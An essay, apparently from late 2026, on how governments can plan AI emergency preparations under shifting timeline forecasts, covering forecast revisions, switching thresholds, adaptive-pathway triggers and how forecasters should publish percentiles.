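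By October the administration had still not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the law professor J. Benton Heath (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Skipping ordinary rulemaking saves time, which is valuable if AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in the 2040s, companies may have spent many years under rules they can't read. A later president could also drop the arrangement at any time. Thirty days is enough to run tests and warn power grid operators, but not to repair much of what the tests reveal.

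California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation but can't block a model under this law. For timing, the law helps mainly by shortening D, the time between a warning sign and officials learning of it. Some other government still needs the power to respond. The law also requires a state agency to review its definitions every year, which is a sensible precaution for a threshold based on computing power.

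Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human control of AI. International rules would avoid a patchwork of national ones and reach companies that Britain can't regulate alone. But if the principles take until the end of 2027 and a law takes three more years, Britain's chance of being too late rises from 17% to 24%. Parliament could avoid most of that increase by passing a short law now that creates the powers, and adding the duties once other countries have agreed on them.

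## Stating the basis of a plan and revising it

If Britain starts work on an AI law in 2027 and finishes at the end of 2030, the forecasts behind it will have changed many times. Forecasters who publish detailed reasoning have moved their predicted dates by years within a few months.

### How far forecasts move

| Forecast | First date | Second date | Third date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, full automation of AI research, 25th percentile | July 2028 (given at the start of 2025) | July 2030 (late 2025) | September 2028 (March 2026) |
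| Greenblatt, same milestone, median | January 2032 | January 2034 | Early 2031 |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Lifland, Automated Coder, median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, explains why he moved his dates later even though AI progress had sped up. The length of task that AI could handle was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. But he had seen good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant AI completing half of all eight-hour software tasks by August, and that jump had not happened.

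AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons for Kokotajlo's move the other way. New models had kept to a fast trend, so he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. On a simple extrapolation, the lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings and brings the date forward by about six months. A large part of the move therefore came from him changing his mind about what the milestone requires.

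Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that METR's November findings about Anthropic implied a speed-up that Kokotajlo's model had rated under 4% likely less than three months earlier. His model was the group's most aggressive.

A project with a two-year lead time can't keep up with revisions like these. Suppose a ministry sets its readiness date by Greenblatt's 25th percentile. Its latest start would have been July 2026 under his first forecast, July 2028 under the second and September 2026 under the third. If it had begun hiring in 2025, stopped when the date moved later and resumed in March 2026, it would have lost months of work, even though the third forecast's date was only two months later than the first's. Under the third forecast, a three-year project would have had to start by September 2025, six months before he gave that forecast.

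### When to revise

A planner needs to act on a new forecast only if it changes which option is best. For the ministry choosing between a crash programme, with a loss of 30, and a steady one, with a loss of 15 + 55*p*, where *p* is the chance of arrival within five years, that happens when *p* crosses 27%.

If we draw a straight line between Greenblatt's 25% and 50% dates, his value of *p* is about 36% at the start of 2025, 29% at the end of that year and 50% in March 2026. All three are above 27%, so a ministry that trusted him would have had no reason to change programmes. At 29%, the steady programme would have cost 31 instead of 30, so choosing it by mistake would have made little difference.

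Changing programmes also has a cost, *c*, in severance pay, new contracts and lost time. The ministry should then move from the steady programme to the crash programme only when

p > (15 + c) / 55,

and back again only when

p < (15 − c) / 55.

If *c* is 5, these thresholds are 36% and 18%. When the forecast is between them, as the running example's 31% is, the ministry should keep whichever programme it already has. If no AI arrives and nobody learns anything else, the five-year chance rises to 35% by the start of 2029 and then falls, so time alone would never justify a switch. The ministry should compare each forecast with the thresholds, not with last quarter's forecast, because several small changes can add up to cross a threshold.

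The same reasoning applies to a readiness date. Being two years off the best date can raise the expected loss by as little as 10%. If rearranging the project would cost more than that increase, the ministry should keep the date it has.

News may also concern a different milestone from the one in the plan. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the November findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. A ministry preparing for automated AI research therefore had more reason to revise its plan than one preparing for superintelligence.

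### Moving from early plans to late ones

We can use the ministry's two programmes to test the argument that planners can move more easily from early work to late work than from late to early. Suppose *p* is 27%, where the programmes are about equally good, and new evidence in a year will move it to either 45% or 9%, with equal chances. The table gives the expected loss if the ministry then makes the best choice available, ignoring anything that happens during the first year.

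| Cost of switching | Start with the crash programme | Start with the steady programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to leave the crash programme, 10 to join it late | 26.0 | 29.9 |
| 10 to leave the crash programme, 2 to join it late | 30.0 | 26.0 |

The first row supports the usual claim. The claim fits a team of engineers and investigators, who can go back to ordinary work if AI progress is slow but would take years to recruit in an emergency. The second row covers the exceptions. Exhausted staff may leave the field, and a student who gave up a degree may not get the place back. A minister who announced a date will find it harder to get money for the next plan if nothing happened by then. Slow work that can't wait, such as negotiating a treaty, is another exception.

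Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than a 2027 timeline allows, as well as plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. He also worries that some people overreacted to METR's findings by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. A plan based on an early date needs a budget for its second and third years, even if the planners doubt they will use it.

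### What waiting is worth

If the ministry could wait for the new evidence before choosing, and the delay itself caused no loss, its expected loss would be 25, because half the time it would choose the crash programme and lose 30, and half the time it would choose the steady one and lose about 20. If it chooses now, its expected loss is about 30. The difference of 5 is the *option value* of waiting, and the ministry should wait only if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

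The option value of waiting comes entirely from the evidence gained in the meantime. If *p* is still 27% after a year, the ministry faces the same choice with a year less to prepare. In the running example, quiet years provide very little evidence, and there is a 10% chance that AI arrives within the first two years. If the uncertainty ends only when AI arrives, waiting has no option value.

Some evidence comes earlier, as it did in November, but more data won't necessarily narrow the forecast. When a reader asked whether another year would reduce the uncertainty about the Automated Coder, a reply on the AI Futures Project blog said that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". If the milestone begins to look further away, the probability spreads over more years.

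A planner needs the evidence at least one lead time before AI arrives. Suppose the emergency unit, which costs $100 million a year and prevents a $10 billion loss, takes six months to set up, and a warning sign may appear a year before AI arrives. Keeping the unit from the start of 2027 until arrival costs $1.76 billion on average in the running example. Waiting for the sign costs only $50 million if it appears, but $10 billion if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average only if the sign has at least an 83% chance of appearing in time. If the unit takes two years to set up, the sign would come too late for the ministry, however dependable it is.

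### Adaptive pathways

Water planners in the Netherlands have a method for deciding which actions can wait and what should start them. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set it out in eight steps. Here a ministry applies them to AI emergencies:

1. *Define success and list the main uncertainties.* The ministry wants a trained team to be able to respond to a serious AI incident within a day.
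2. *Look for gaps between that goal and the present or possible futures.* It has no team now, and needs one soonest if AI research is automated early.
3. *List possible actions.* It could keep a list of officials on call, set up a standing unit or run a round-the-clock centre.
4. *Estimate each action's "sell-by date"*, the point at which it no longer achieves the goal. The on-call list might be enough while incidents are rare, and the standing unit until AI research is close to full automation.
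5. *Join the actions into pathways.* One goes from the list to the unit to the centre, and another goes straight to the centre.
6. *Choose a few preferred pathways* that suit people with different outlooks, such as those who expect AI early and those who expect it late.
7. *Add contingency actions.* The ministry chooses *signposts*, which are facts to monitor, and *triggers*, which are values of those facts that set off an action.
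8. *Write the plan.* It lists what to do now, what can wait, and what the ministry has to do now to keep later options open.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the Netherlands. They estimated that the current policy would work for about 30 years and that improvements would add about 10. The date when a policy stops working, which they call its sell-by date, only needs to be "roughly right". They also look for choices that rule out others. For example, if the Dutch respond to a rising sea by installing large pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, they can no longer raise the lake to store more water for droughts.

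Anthropic's safety policy contains a possible trigger for opening the ministry's round-the-clock centre. The company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would follow. Their central estimates ran from February 2027 to mid-2028, which would give roughly 3 to 20 months of warning. The plan could therefore read: "When outside evaluators find that a leading company has passed this threshold, open the round-the-clock centre within two months." That deadline fits within even the shortest estimate, unlike a two-year project, which would overrun the longest.

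The ministry would have to name the evaluators in advance. That same month, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from METR's report that the company had already passed it. METR itself would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The public report also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, so a government that wants to use this trigger needs access to evidence the companies keep private.

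The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than its size. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast. Tadepalli finds such figures implausible. He calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI researchers' answers to a similar question imply a gain of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI does. For a cheap action such as opening the centre, the ministry can rely on the speed alone. Before a costly one, it should check the cause, because a speed-up that comes from buying more computers is less likely to lead to further speed-ups.

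A signpost can also stop being useful as AI improves. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete half of all software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. A ministry that had set its trigger at 24 hours could not have told whether AI had reached it, because the test had too few hard tasks left. A plan that relies on one measure therefore needs a second one ready.

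### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

Planners also have to tell other people what their dates mean, and *AI 2027* shows how easily this goes wrong. The first draft dates from January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander said the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one in which AI moves faster than in about 80% of the futures the team considered possible. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland also says that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work.

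A reader of Toby Ord's essay for Forethought called the choice of 2027 "a bit disingenuous". This reader expected the public to dismiss the authors if 2027 passed quietly, and would have preferred a year from 2028 to 2030. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that choosing the most likely year is fair if it falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. The scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view. The co-author thought this better than design by committee, but later added that pushing for a compromise date might have been reasonable. Another reader defended an early year, arguing that people need warning of a serious risk even when it is less than 50% likely.

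A detailed story also tends to move too quickly because its writers leave out delays that are each unlikely. Lifland describes the same problem with dramatic events. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely version of the next month will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years.

The confusion that critics feared came within a year. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the newspapers had compared his old most likely year with new medians or model results, some of which used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years. Measuring from 2027, his old most likely year, makes the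 delay look a year longer. The group admitted that it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It had already added a note to the scenario in November 2025 to clarify that 2027 was never a confident prediction.

The title was not a good way to communicate a forecast, because most readers saw one year and took it for a prediction. The year may still prove right, since the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, but that would not change how readers understood the title. A story needs dates, so the early year was defensible there, but the title did not need it.

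### Publishing a median, an early date or several percentiles

A forecaster can help planners by publishing more than one number. The table shows what planners can get from each choice of what to publish in the running example.

| What the forecaster publishes | Dates | What a planner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2036 | Plan when late and early years cost the same |
| 10% date | 2029 | Plan when a late year costs nine times as much |
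| 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles | 2031, 2036, 2046 | Plan for cost ratios from 3 to 1/3 |
| 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles | 2028, 2031, 2036, 2046, 2087 | Plan for cost ratios from 19 to 1/19 |

With five percentiles, a planner can estimate the ones in between. The 10th percentile is a quarter of the way from the 5th (1.3 years) to the 25th (4.1 years), which gives 2.0 years, the correct answer. With only three, the planner has to guess the shape of the early tail. A straight line from today to the 25th percentile gives 1.6 years, about five months too early. A 10% date alone works well for urgent preparations, but it will probably pass before the milestone arrives and make the forecaster look wrong. Lifland and colleagues published the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in August, which is a good compromise for specialists. Forecasters should also state the chance that the milestone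 never arrives.

Readers of Ord's essay discussed how to describe timeline forecasts to the public. One suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, since American colleges describe applicants' test scores in a similar way. Another thought three numbers would confuse over 90% of people. Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is short and easy to understand, but "can't rule out" could mean 1% or 30%. Giving the chance of arrival before each date removes the ambiguity without making the sentence much longer. In the running example, a minister could say that there is about a 1-in-6 chance of arrival before 2030 and a 6-in-10 chance before 2040.

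### A written record

A planner should write down the basis of a plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. The entries below are for an emergency unit that takes 18 months to set up.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | Full automation of AI research at a leading company |
| Source | The running example, as of the start of 2027, with no conditions |
| Cost ratio | A late year costs nine times as much as an early one, in the minister's judgement |
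| Percentile and readiness date | 10th, start of 2029 |
| Lead time | 18 months, so work starts by mid-2027 |
| Trigger | Named outside evaluators find AI progress at twice its historical rate; the unit moves to round-the-clock work within two months |
| When to revise | The 10th percentile moves earlier than mid-2028, so even an immediate start would be too late and the ministry should pay to shorten the work |
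| Review date | July 2027, then every six months and after any trigger |

A real plan would name a published forecast as its source and give the forecast's date and any conditions, such as "no deliberate slowdown". If AI arrives in late 2028, before the unit is ready, readers of these entries can see that the minister knowingly accepted a 10% risk, and can ask whether nine was a reasonable cost ratio.
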